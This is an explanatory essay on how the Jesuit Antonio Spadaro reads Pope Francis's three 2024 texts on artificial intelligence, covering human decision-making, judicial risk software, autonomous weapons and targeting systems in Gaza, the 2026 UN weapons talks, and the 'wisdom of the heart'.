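# Antonio Spadaro on Pope Francis's 2024 Teaching about Artificial Intelligence

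## Spadaro and the three papal texts he interprets

Antonio Spadaro is an Italian Jesuit priest and writer who works as an official of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. Since 2025 he has published essays and interviews on artificial intelligence (AI) and the Church, and in some he interprets Pope Francis's teaching on the subject. Francis, who led the Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, issued three texts on AI within six months: a message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, a message for the World Day of Social Communications dated 24 January, and an address to G7 leaders on 14 June.

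### From a Jesuit journal to a Vatican office

Spadaro was born in Messina in 1966 and edited *La Civiltà Cattolica* from 2011 to 2023. The journal belongs to the Jesuits, the religious order of which Francis was also a member. Its standing is unusual because the Vatican's Secretariat of State reviews its articles before publication. According to *Antonio Spadaro*, a contributor profile in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, Francis chose Spadaro to conduct his first interview as pope, which was later published as the book *My Door Is Always Open*.

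In September 2023 Francis named him to the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department for Catholic schools, universities and the arts. Spadaro is its undersecretary, ranking below the prefect and the secretary, and Pearls and Irritations' *Antonio Spadaro* (2026), an author's note on an Australian opinion site, still lists him in that post. His department was one of the two that issued the Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, so some of the Vatican teaching about AI that he comments on comes partly from his own office.

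His interest in digital culture predates the post. In 2012 he set out what he called "cybertheology", the study of what Christian faith means for people whose thinking and relationships have already been shaped by digital networks. He distinguishes it from ordinary technology ethics. In the newspaper *La Repubblica*, Spadaro (2025) wrote that it should examine the meaning of life in an age of data and not reduce the faith to ethical codes for start-up founders.

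Spadaro has also written about AI as a matter of justice, in an article with Twomey. *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia sociale* begins with the poor in a world dominated by big data, and argues that the balance of benefit and risk will depend on the people who pioneer and build the technology. The reprint is undated, so it cannot serve as evidence of how Spadaro read Francis's three texts.

Spadaro was close to Francis, but the press linked the pope's G7 address to Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches the ethics of technology and sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol (2024) interviewed Benanti for *La Croix* the day before the speech and presented him as the theologian who had advised the pope on AI. In *La Repubblica*, Rociola (2024) reported that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, was the first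 to discuss the subject with Francis. The headline of *La doctrine de Léon XIV sur l'IA*, an interview published in May 2026 by the French review Le Grand Continent (Gressani 2026), described Spadaro as the Jesuit who had advised Francis, but this refers to a general relationship with the pope and is not evidence that Spadaro drafted anything on AI.

### The peace message, the communications message and the G7 address

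Francis wrote the peace message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He signed it on 8 December 2023, and the Holy See Press Office published it on 14 December, so the year of the message is easy to confuse with the year of the occasion. Popes publish a message for this day every year and release it some weeks ahead so that governments and dioceses have it in time.

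Francis addressed the text to Catholics, heads of state and government, leaders of other religions and civil society, and "all the men and women of our time". It has eight numbered sections and runs to about 3,000 words in English. Francis argues that technical development is true progress only if it improves life for all of humanity, and he discusses areas where it may fail to do so, including credit and asylum decisions, surveillance, employment and weapons. He ends by asking states for a binding treaty.

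The communications message followed about six weeks later and, at about 2,000 words, is shorter than the peace message. Francis (2024) opens *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* by referring back to the peace message, then narrows the subject to information and the media. The natural audience is journalists and people who work in Church communications, but Francis writes that the changes AI brings affect everyone, not only professionals. He mainly argues that people need a "wisdom of the heart", a human capacity to see things whole and judge them well, to use the new systems without losing something of themselves. According to the Vatican bulletin that carried the Italian text, *Intelligenza artificiale e sapienza del cuore* (Francis, 2024), many countries would keep World Communications Day on 12 May 2024.

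Of the three texts, the G7 address had the smallest and most powerful audience. On 14 June 2024, at Borgo Egnazia in Puglia, Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit. He opened a joint session attended by the G7 leaders and their guests, who included the heads of state or government of India, Brazil, Turkey and Kenya. He describes AI as a tool, but an unusual one because it can make its own choices in pursuit of a goal. He concludes from this that decisions must stay with people and that politics has to create the conditions for AI to be used well.

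The Holy See Press Office's bulletin for that day, *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), contains two versions of this address, the full text Francis had prepared and the speech as he gave it. The prepared text is about as long as the peace message and has eighteen notes. Fontana (2024), in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa*, an unfriendly editorial in a conservative Catholic daily, reported that the spoken version was shorter and included improvised remarks, while the distributed text contained lengthy technical analysis. Quotations of "what Francis told the G7" may therefore come from either version. The English text in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) is the full prepared text, which is the better guide to his reasoning.

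The three texts are closely connected. Francis begins the G7 address with a quotation from the peace message, and six of the address's eighteen notes refer to that message. Spadaro reasonably treats the three texts as one line of teaching that Francis adapted to different audiences.

### What binds a Catholic, and what does not

Catholics give the most weight to a pope's rare solemn definitions of doctrine, much less to encyclicals (long teaching letters), and less again to annual messages and speeches. But *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 constitution on the Church, calls for a religious assent of mind and will to a pope's teaching even when he is not solemnly defining a doctrine. It adds that the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a teaching, and the way he speaks show how strongly he intends it.

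Francis's texts on AI rank modestly by the first of those tests. But a demand he repeats, such as the one for human control over weapons, which he made to the whole world in the peace message and again to the G7, has more weight than a remark he makes once. Francis also makes factual claims about technology, which a Catholic may test against the evidence like anyone else. He told the G7 leaders, for instance, that generative AI only rearranges what it finds and develops no new concepts.

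Spadaro ranks the earlier documents in much the same way. Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, and Spadaro (2026), in *"Magnifica Humanitas". Il Vaticano e l'algoritmo*, wrote that until then the Holy See had lacked a solemn pronouncement on the subject. The encyclical also raised the standing of Francis's work somewhat. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, says that he need not treat AI comprehensively because "authoritative contributions" already exist, and his note to that sentence lists both of Francis's messages. He cites the peace message in the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, the Holy See's official record, where it fills eleven pages.

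A commentator's reading has none of this authority, whatever office he holds. An undersecretary who writes in a newspaper speaks for himself, and Catholics are not obliged to assent to his view of what a pope meant. Spadaro knew Francis for a long time, and his reading could still have value as testimony if he reported what Francis had told him about these texts, but he doesn't do so in his essays on the two popes. Their only personal recollection is of Francis in the Philippines, warning an engineering student about people who become "museums", full of data but without wisdom. Spadaro's reading therefore has to be judged by how well it fits the published words.

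### Spadaro's comments in order of date

No article or interview has come to light in which Spadaro discussed any of the three texts between December 2023 and the end of 2024, though others commented on them at the time. Writing in the Catholic daily *Avvenire* the day after the G7 session, Benanti (2024) called the speech a historic moment and placed it in continuity with the whole pontificate. In the same month an Italian publisher brought out a volume of commentaries on the communications message. *Avvenire* printed an extract, *L'intelligenza artificiale è un'opportunità per la rinascita spirituale?* (Floridi, 2024), and listed all eighteen contributors, who include Benanti but not Spadaro. Spadaro may well have spoken about the texts somewhere in 2024, but any account of his reading has to rely on what he wrote in 2025 and 2026.

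The earliest of these later pieces is the *La Repubblica* article, which appeared on 7 May 2025, the day the cardinals began to elect a new pope. Spadaro wrote it to tell readers that the next pope would have to face AI. He wrote that AI was no longer only an instrument and had become an ecosystem that shapes thought and desire. To support the claim that faith has a stake in this, he cited Francis's statement at the G7 that to speak of technology is to speak of what it means to be human.

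The quotation is accurate, but Spadaro stops halfway through the sentence. Francis goes on to say that humans are beings "who possess both freedom and responsibility", and adds that this "means speaking about ethics". Spadaro instead turns to what he calls spiritual intelligence, which looks for meaning beyond predictive answers. The idea of an "ecosystem" is also Spadaro's own. Francis said at the G7 that AI is "above all else a tool", though a special kind, and he expected complex tools to shape their makers' lives more than simple ones had. The two positions are compatible, but Spadaro's claim is stronger.

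The main text came some months later. UCA News, a Catholic news agency that covers Asia, published an essay by Spadaro, which Pearls and Irritations republished on 3 February 2026 as *Artificial intelligence as seen by two popes*. Spadaro looks back on the first eight months of Leo's pontificate, which began in May 2025, so he is very unlikely to have finished the essay before January 2026.

From May 2026, Spadaro writes about Leo. He wrote the essay on the Vatican and the algorithm between the signing of the encyclical and its presentation on 25 May, and his interview with Le Grand Continent is dated the day of the presentation. Another interview, in *To Dwell in Possibility* (Spadaro and Jacobson, 2026), followed on 9 June. The latest item is a set of lecture notes dated 19 November, in *Magnifica e ferita* (Spadaro, 2026), where he reads the encyclical as a document on algorithms that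 culminates in the Christian belief that God became flesh. In the May essay, his account of what Leo could build on starts with *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 and omits the peace message, the communications message and the G7 address. The *La Repubblica* article and the essay on the two popes are therefore the most important sources for his view of Francis.

### The thesis of the essay on the two popes

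Spadaro's thesis is that Francis left his successor an open question, and that the conversation between the two pontificates concerns technology "only indirectly". In his view the two popes are really discussing what it means to be human "in an age of thinking machines". Near the end he restates this as a choice, saying that what AI can do matters less than what people want to do with it and who they want to be.

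In the essay, Spadaro attributes ideas and phrases to Francis without naming any of the three texts, and he mixes them with a line from *Dilexit nos*, Francis's last encyclical, which is about the heart of Jesus. A reader who wants to check him has to match each phrase to its source. Some are easy to match. The idea of a binding treaty comes from the peace message, and the wisdom of the heart comes from the communications message.

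All three texts support the thesis itself. Francis writes in the communications message that the spread of AI "leads inevitably to deeper questions about the nature of human beings". In the peace message he says that machine learning raises questions about the meaning of human life and the mind's capacity to reach truth, and that nobody can draft good guidelines for AI without facing such questions. The line from the G7 address is the plainest statement of the theme.

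The word "indirectly" is harder to defend. Francis spends a whole section of the G7 address on how algorithms process data. He needs it because his warnings about software that advises judges on prisoners depend on what the software can and cannot take into account. Much of the peace message concerns jobs, discrimination, arms and law. These passages are directly about technology and its regulation, and the reasons for caring about them come from the question of what a human being is. Spadaro does discuss regulation, so he leaves out less than his thesis might suggest. But it is Spadaro who makes the human question the real subject and the machines an occasion for raising it. This ranking is close to what he had wanted from cybertheology since 2012.

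## Why decisions must stay with people, above all in war

Of the three texts, the G7 address contains Francis's fullest argument that people must keep the power to decide. In his essay on the two popes, Spadaro reduces that argument to a sentence about conscience and a closing example from war, leaving out the reasoning Francis uses to connect them.

### Choice and decision in the G7 address

Francis begins by contrasting AI with a knife, which stays under its user's control. In the full text from the Holy See Press Office, he grants that an AI system can make choices "independent of the person" if its designers built it that way. This concession helps his argument, because a program that sorts thousands of job applications overnight is plainly choosing in some sense.

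He calls what the machine does a "technical choice among several possibilities", which it makes by applying fixed criteria or by drawing inferences from statistics. A loan program, for example, could apply a criterion by rejecting every applicant below a certain income, or use statistical inference to rank applicants by how closely they resemble people who repaid in the past.

Human beings choose too, but Francis says they are also "capable of deciding" in their hearts. He describes a decision as a "more strategic element of a choice" that "demands a practical evaluation". This is vague, but he gives an example from his listeners' own work. People who govern must sometimes make decisions that affect many others, and for this they need wisdom. He names *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. For Aristotle, phronesis is the ability to see what is good to do in a particular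 situation, and it depends on experience and character as well as reasoning. A doctor who knows every rule for allocating intensive care still needs phronesis to decide which of two patients gets the last bed.

Later in the address Francis adds that making an ethical decision means considering an action's outcomes, "the values at stake" and the duties that follow from those values. A program can find the most efficient route to a goal, but people have to decide whether the goal is worth the harm it will do to a particular person.

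Francis warns that humanity would face "a future without hope" if people lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on what machines choose. He concludes that there must be "a space for proper human control" over the choices AI programs make, and that human dignity depends on it. The Italian text, which Il Corriere del Giorno's *Discorso Papa G7* (2024) reproduces, has "controllo significativo" where the English has "proper human control". A closer translation would be "significant" or "meaningful" control, and "meaningful human control" is a standard phrase in diplomatic debates about weapons. Italian readers could notice an allusion to those debates that the English translation loses.

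Francis says that decision-making must "always be left to the human person", but he asks only for a space of human control over what machines choose, so he evidently doesn't expect a person to approve every output. He doesn't say how to tell which outputs need a human decision.

He also relies on two different reasons, and only one depends on what machines can do. If people must decide because machines lack practical wisdom, then a machine that judged well would weaken the case. Responsibility is a stronger reason, because other people can ask whoever made a decision to justify it, and can blame or punish that person if the justification fails. Being accurate does not make a program answerable in this way. Francis doesn't mention responsibility in the passage on decisions, though he has just told the leaders that human beings have it.

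### Software that advises judges

Francis's main civilian example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home by predicting how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. The software uses predetermined categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments. Francis says this can also give it access to private data such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating. A prisoner's ethnic classification, or a parking fine left unpaid years ago, may then affect the decision.

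He objects that the categories may carry prejudice, as part of his wider claim that algorithms are not neutral. He also argues that a machine cannot take into account that human beings "are always developing" and can surprise others by what they do.

Taken literally, this second objection is too strong. A forecast that a prisoner has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending already allows for surprises, since it implies that about thirty in a hundred similar prisoners will not reoffend. But the forecast describes a group, and the judge has to rule on one person. The judge cannot learn from the percentage whether this prisoner is among the thirty, or how much risk the public should accept to give someone a chance to change. The second question is about values, and better data would not answer it. Francis (2023) had made a similar point in *Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace*,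 writing that algorithms offer "only statistical approximations" of the future and must not remove the possibility of a person "leaving his or her past behind".

In this example the judge still signs the order, but Francis worries that the method "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word". A judge's control can become a formality, for instance if a judge with a long list of cases finds it easier to follow the score than to explain a departure from it. Human judges also have prejudices and generalise from past cases, so Francis's argument does not prove that courts would do better without such software, but it does give judges a reason to treat the score as one piece of evidence among others.

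### The call to ban lethal autonomous weapons

Francis turns to war immediately after his sentence about human control and dignity. "Precisely in this regard", he says, it is urgent to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". These weapons can select and attack people without a person deciding on each attack. He wants states to begin with a concrete commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He states the rule without exceptions: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

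Elsewhere in the address Francis lets machines choose as long as people decide, but he rules out letting a machine even choose to kill someone. He may not have weighed the word "choose" so carefully, but the stricter rule suits the case, because nobody can undo a killing the way an appeal court can correct a bad ruling on home confinement. In *Pope to G7*, the Vatican's own news report, Tulloch presented the ban as an example of the general principle that important decisions belong to people.

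The peace message contains the reason that the G7 address leaves unstated. Autonomous weapons, Francis wrote, "can never be morally responsible subjects", because programming cannot reproduce the human capacity for moral judgement. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, nobody can hold it to account, and no person decided on that attack. The commander who deployed the weapon is responsible for deploying it, but may not have known whom it would attack, or when. The commander therefore answers for taking a risk, not for a judgement about the people who died.

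In the same section Francis observes that remote-controlled weapons have already weakened people's sense of the devastation they cause and of their own responsibility for it. Having a human operator therefore does not guarantee a considered decision. Francis asked there for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight", but not for a ban. Of the three texts, only the G7 address calls for one. Vatican diplomats had already been asking for a ban for about a decade, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

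The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who act out of fear, anger and exhaustion. This is the best-known argument for autonomous weapons. It is an empirical claim, and Francis offers no evidence against it. His position doesn't need any, because a weapon that made fewer mistakes still couldn't be held responsible for them. That reasoning won't satisfy a reader who cares only about the number of civilian deaths.

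### Spadaro's version and the missing word "conscience"

Spadaro makes a parallel argument in a short passage of the essay that Pearls and Irritations republished. He writes that true intelligence is the one that "chooses responsibly, with conscience", not the kind that analyses data, and sums it up as "the one who discerns". These lines appear without quotation marks in a paragraph about Leo XIV, so they are best read as Spadaro's own summary of Leo's thinking. They do not report anything Francis said to the G7.

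Spadaro's wording departs from Francis's in several ways. He says that the intelligent person "chooses", the verb Francis had used for machines, and so loses the distinction between choice and decision. He asks what real intelligence is, whereas Francis asks who should make the final decision, a question that a law or a court procedure can settle. Spadaro also replaces Francis's phronesis with discernment, which among Jesuits means reflectively weighing a situation before God in order to choose well, a practice that goes back to the order's founder, Ignatius of Loyola. Prime ministers of any religion or none can accept phronesis as a standard for their work, but Jesuit discernment would also require them to weigh matters before God. Francis did use the word in the peace message, but in a broader sense, for the "ethical and juridical discernment" needed to draft rules.

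Spadaro's other addition, conscience, answers a complaint from 2024. *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary written for the Italian online daily Il Sussidiario the day after the speech, praised the passage on deciding but objected that Francis "never speaks of conscience" and so reduces AI to an ethical theme, as if it were merely a tool for people to use well or badly.

The address does not use the word "conscience", but it does refer to the idea. When Francis says that people feel within themselves a call to something beyond them, he cites in brackets section 16 of *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world. That section is about conscience, which the bishops describe as a person's most secret core, where he is alone with God. They also write of a law that God has placed in the human heart, and in the Vatican's Italian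 text of the address (2024), each person decides "in cuor suo", in his own heart. Spadaro's "with conscience" therefore makes explicit what Francis had left in a reference that few of the leaders would have looked up.

It answers only part of the complaint, because the Italian *coscienza* means both conscience and consciousness. The critic in Il Sussidiario also says that humanity has never come so close to seeing a *coscienza* take shape in front of it, and asks whether AI could become conscious and what a human being is. Spadaro makes the second question the real subject of his essay. He makes assertions about machine consciousness, such as that a machine can "process but not judge". They may be right, but he gives no argument that would persuade someone who doubts them.

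### Gospel and the officer who approves

Spadaro ends the essay, in the text at Pearls and Irritations, with a war in the Middle East. He writes that an army bombed civilians and let an AI system called Gospel, a name he finds telling, pick the targets. He concludes that people need compassion, which he says no machine will ever learn. He names no country and gives no source, but Gospel is the English name of Habsora, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza.

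The Vatican's newspaper had linked the G7 address to Gaza well before Spadaro did. L'Osservatore Romano's *AI that kills* (2024), published in English a week after the summit, called events in Gaza "a dramatic warning" and relied on reports by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Spadaro mentions only one army, but Lombardo and Bresolin (2024), who covered the summit for the Italian daily La Stampa, noted that the Vatican newspaper's front-page analysis also described Ukrainian and Russian operations.

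In November 2023, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Gospel used AI to generate bombing targets far faster than human analysts had. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said in an interview before the war that the old methods produced about fifty targets a year in Gaza, compared with a hundred a day with AI during the fighting of May 2021. The military said that Gospel produces a recommendation for an intelligence analyst, who makes a separate identification, and that the aim is for the two to match completely.

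On that account, Spadaro is right that the system picked out targets, but he omits the human approval, and much of the moral question depends on it. Gospel is also not a lethal autonomous weapon, because it proposes targets but cannot attack them. It has more in common with the software that advises judges, and a treaty that banned only lethal autonomous weapons would leave it legal.

So it matters most whether the officer who approves a recommendation actually decides anything. The best-known evidence on how quickly officers approve targets concerns Lavender, a different Israeli system, which marked people rather than buildings as targets. Abraham reported in April 2024 that officers spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The military rejected this account and said its systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

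Francis expects some decisions to be "dramatic and urgent", so speed alone doesn't rule out a real decision. An experienced surgeon can decide well in seconds, but the surgeon sees the patient, knows what to look for and is free to stop. An officer with twenty seconds has time to confirm only one fact about a target. The law of war requires more, including a judgement on whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to the military gain. This is the sort of "practical evaluation" that Francis says a decision demands. An officer who merely confirms the fact has approved a strike without deciding on it in his sense, and the machine's choice is in effect final.

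Commanders make a decision when they set the rules for acceptable targets and civilian losses, and they answer for it, as does the officer who signed. A defender of the practice could call this the real decision, but a rule fixed in advance cannot account for the family that moved into the building yesterday. Practical wisdom deals with such particulars, so someone has to look at them before the strike.

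How far this criticism applies to Gospel depends on how long analysts had, what evidence they saw, and how often and why they refused a recommendation. Only the military can fully supply these facts. Kochavi said about half of the AI's targets were attacked. That may mean people were rejecting many of them, but a shortage of aircraft would have the same effect.

Leo XIV's encyclical deals with such cases more directly than Francis's ban does. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes Leo as saying that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision needs "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". An officer who cannot see why the software selected a building, and has no time to find out, lacks that kind of control.

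Spadaro's appeal to compassion has a basis in Francis, who wrote in the peace message that algorithms must not set aside "compassion, mercy and forgiveness". But Spadaro never mentions Francis's call to ban autonomous weapons, which is his most specific demand about war and would have suited Spadaro's example. A compassionate officer who has twenty seconds and no authority to refuse can do little for the people in the building. Rules on time, evidence and the right to refuse would help more, and states would have to agree on them.

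### The UN talks in late 2026

States negotiate on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted it to start negotiations on a binding instrument. In a joint statement in August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned of "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as quoted in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. Leo also appealed to the states on 30 October. During the conference, the ICRC again urged governments to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, in *Autonomous weapons*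 (2026).

The Holy See submitted a position paper that, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and for a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or that states can expect to cause accidental casualties. According to InfoVaticana, the Vatican's diplomats argued that judging proportionality and distinguishing fighters from civilians require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. This argument applies Francis's point about phronesis to the law of war. The diplomats also warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact unpredictably and set off a rapid escalation, which should worry even governments that have no interest in the Vatican's view of the human person.

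Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but they did not succeed. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language.

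The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might be seen as falling short. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. The states still decide by consensus, so a single country can also block whatever text they produce by 2028.

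## The wisdom of the heart and what machines imitate

At the G7 summit Francis argued about who should make a decision. In the communications message almost five months earlier, he had written that people need a wisdom of the heart to judge well. Spadaro takes up that phrase in his essay on the two popes and makes claims about machines that go further than Francis's.

### What Francis means by the heart

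Francis uses the word "heart" as the Bible does, for "the place of freedom and decision-making", so it includes much of the thinking that English speakers usually associate with the head. It also includes emotions, desires and dreams, as well as a person's encounter with God. In one passage he cites, King Solomon asks God for a listening heart because he has to govern a people and tell good from evil.

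Wisdom of the heart is the virtue of joining things that people tend to consider separately. Francis lists the whole and its parts, decisions and their consequences, nobility and vulnerability, the past and the future, and the individual and the community. Suppose an editor has a genuine photograph of a wounded child. She can check its source, and software can estimate how many people will click on it. She still has to consider what the picture will do to the family, whether it helps readers understand the war, and whether she would print it if the child came from her own town. None of these settles the matter alone, so she has to consider them together.

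Francis also calls this wisdom a gift of the Holy Spirit, which lets people look at things "with God's eyes". A non-believer can accept it as a virtue without believing that it comes from the Spirit, and most of the practical advice still applies: this wisdom takes time, requires listening to others, and grows through contact between generations. The philosopher Floridi noticed a different difficulty, which is that Francis appeals to the solidarity of all humanity yet starts from the individual heart. Floridi calls this approach almost Pascalian, after the seventeenth-century thinker who wrote that the heart has reasons unknown to reason. Francis's definition partly answers this worry, because its last pair in the Italian text is "l'io e il noi", the I and the we, so a person who ignored others would not be wise in his sense.

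"Such wisdom cannot be sought from machines," Francis continues. He concedes that they store and correlate data far better than people do, but says that human beings alone are "capable of making sense of that data". In the Italian, he writes that decoding the data's meaning "spetta all'uomo e solo a lui" (is up to human beings, and to them alone). The English is a claim about what machines cannot do, but the Italian can also mean that the job belongs to people whatever machines can do, as a vote belongs to the voter even if a pollster can predict it.

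### Food for algorithms

Francis wants humanity to wake from an "illusion of omnipotence", the belief that people are self-sufficient and owe nothing to others or to God. He does not put the main blame on machines. He also tells readers to set aside catastrophic predictions. He quotes Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian who a century ago urged people to enter into technological change while staying alert to anything inhumane in it.

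Near the end, Francis poses a choice between becoming "fodder for algorithms" and nourishing our hearts with freedom. The Italian text uses the plainer word "cibo" (food). A person can become food in this sense on a video platform, which records what she watches, uses that record to predict what will keep her watching, and shows it to her. Her viewing then supplies data for the next prediction. Francis does not describe this mechanism, but he warns of echo chambers and of calculations that "reduce individuals to data".

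The viewer can close the app but not change how it ranks videos, so Francis also asks how to make ranking criteria transparent and how to get platforms to accept responsibility for content as editors do. He wants regulation but says it is not enough.

In the Italian version of his last sentence, Francis hopes that wisdom will help people "allineare", or align, AI systems with a fully human communication. The English translation loses this verb and has "put" them "at the service of" it. AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue what people intend. Francis may not have had the technical term in mind, but his sentence raises the question of what people should want a system to be aligned with, which engineering cannot answer.

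### Cognitive pollution and the crisis of truth

Francis uses "cognitive pollution" to mean the distortion of reality by partly or wholly false stories that people believe and pass on as true. He connects it with the older problem of fake news, which can now use deepfakes, images that look plausible but are false. He also mentions recordings that use a person's voice to say things the person never said. "I too have been an object of this," he adds, probably thinking of the picture of him in a white puffer jacket that fooled many people in March 2023. Simulation can be useful in certain fields, he says, but it becomes "perverse when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality".

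Francis also worries about data that is accurate. He writes that representing reality as big data entails "a substantial loss of the truth of things", because information also involves bodies, faces and compassion. His example is war reporting. A casualty count may be correct, but reporters who go to the war zone let others see what they saw, and some die doing it. He accepts AI in journalism if it supports reporting on the ground and does not replace it. He also asks how to make clear whether a video portrays an event or simulates it.

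In the essay that Pearls and Irritations republished, Spadaro borrows the phrase "cognitive pollution" but widens it to cover the effects of a digital ecosystem "increasingly governed by optimisation and calculation". He adds that fake news and deepfakes are "symptoms of a deeper crisis of truth". Francis does not say this in the communications message, though his sentence about big data comes close.

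In an earlier essay, *Religion in the age of algorithms*, Spadaro (2025) argues that personalised feeds show people only what resembles them. Information becomes "a mirror, not a window", and anyone who thinks differently starts to look like a threat. This gives people a motive to share a fake that suits them without asking whether it is true. He finds a related fault in some Catholic influencers, who think a post "works" because it attracts attention.

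This account plausibly explains partisan rumour, but it fits fraud poorly. A woman who sends money because she hears her son's cloned voice on the telephone cares about the truth. The criminal exploits her trust in her son, and she needs a way to verify the call. Francis's practical questions, about tracing sources and telling a simulation from a record, apply to both cases, but Spadaro leaves them out.

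### The person as a "non-computable" value

In the text at Pearls and Irritations, Spadaro writes that Francis insisted on a wisdom of the heart "that cannot be encoded" and on the person as a "non-computable, non-substitutable value". Only "wisdom of the heart" is in quotation marks in the essay, and neither of the other phrases appears in the communications message. The vocabulary is Spadaro's, and he also uses it for Leo XIV, crediting Leo's Catholicism in the Spadaro and Jacobson interview with the conviction that people's "worth is not computable".

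Spadaro uses "non-computable" to mean that no score expresses what a person is worth and that one person cannot replace another, rather than in the mathematical sense of a problem no algorithm can solve. Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in 1785 between things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. Francis comes close to this when he warns against denying "the uniqueness of each individual", so Spadaro paraphrases him fairly. The principle still allows some scores. A hospital may rank patients by urgency, provided nobody treats the ranking as a measure of the patients' worth.

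The "cannot be encoded" claim is a weaker argument. Language models learn the rules of good English from training examples, without anyone writing those rules into them. In his lecture notes of 19 November 2026, Spadaro himself quotes Leo's observation that modern AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". A skill that no programmer could write down may therefore emerge from training. Francis denies wisdom to machines because he regards it as partly a gift from God. That reason does not depend on how engineers make the machines, but it will persuade only people who share his belief.

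Spadaro also quotes Francis as writing that "not everything that is technically possible is morally acceptable". He gives no source, the sentence is not in the communications message, and its origin remains untraced. The principle is old in Catholic teaching. The Vatican's 1987 instruction on bioethics, *Donum Vitae*, has almost the same sentence, so readers can learn little from it about Francis's view of AI in particular.

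### Poetry, love and a man in a box

Spadaro calls it a paradox that the better machines imitate people, the more people risk losing themselves. He does not explain in the essay how this would happen, but in the *La Repubblica* article of May 2025 he feared that people would adopt the logic and pace of machines until they confused discernment with efficiency and thought with output. He cited the philosopher Günther Anders on "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel before the powerful things they have made. A student who watches a machine write an essay in seconds may come to see her own slow drafting as a defect and give it up, or she may understand better why she wants to write her own. Spadaro offers no evidence about which reaction is more common.

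In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) raises a similar concern without drawing on theology. He thinks the industry is wrong to design machines that mimic human intelligence and should instead build tools that extend what people can do. Companies could correct that error by making different products, but this might not repair the loss Spadaro describes, which lies in how people see themselves.

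His remedy comes from *Dilexit nos*, the encyclical Francis published on 24 October 2024, after all three texts on AI. As Spadaro quotes it, "poetry and love are necessary in order to save what is human" in the era of artificial intelligence. He places the line directly after his remarks on deepfakes but doesn't say how poetry would help against them. A few paragraphs later he asks what it means to be a person when a machine can compose a poem about absence.

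That question complicates the quotation, because a machine that can write the poem seems to have taken over part of the remedy. Francis's own example in the encyclical helps here. He recalls how children press the edges of a home-made pie shut with a fork, and says that no algorithm will capture the nostalgia of that memory. It matters to him that somebody lived it. If a language model produced the same lines as a widower's poem about absence, they would not come from a loss that anyone had lived through.

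Spadaro wrongly describes Kōbō Abe's *The Box Man* as a 1967 short story about a future in which people let artificial copies replace them. It is a 1973 novel about a man who wears a cardboard box and observes the world from inside it. The image of someone who withdraws and only watches still suits Spadaro's point about people who avoid direct contact with life.

### Whether a machine can judge or love

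Spadaro's best-known contrast is that the machine can imitate but not understand, process but not judge, and learn but not love. He writes this in his paragraph on Leo XIV, so he is not reporting Francis's views. Santa Clara University's *On AI and the Ethical Criteria for Assessing Its Benefits and Risks* quotes a December 2025 address in which Leo drew a related distinction between access to data and the ability to derive meaning from it. But Spadaro's three pairs mix claims about what machines can do, whether they understand or feel anything, and whether they can answer for their actions.

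As a claim about performance, "process but not judge" no longer holds for many tasks. Spadaro (2026) observes in *Intelligenza Artificiale e Cura medica*, his notes for a lecture in Pavia, that people have built machines that seem to answer in their place. These machines write, converse, read a CT scan and suggest a therapy. A doctor who reads a scan and suggests a therapy is exercising judgement, and anyone who looks only at results must say the same of software that does it equally well. The systems of late 2026 can also write words that some people find comforting.

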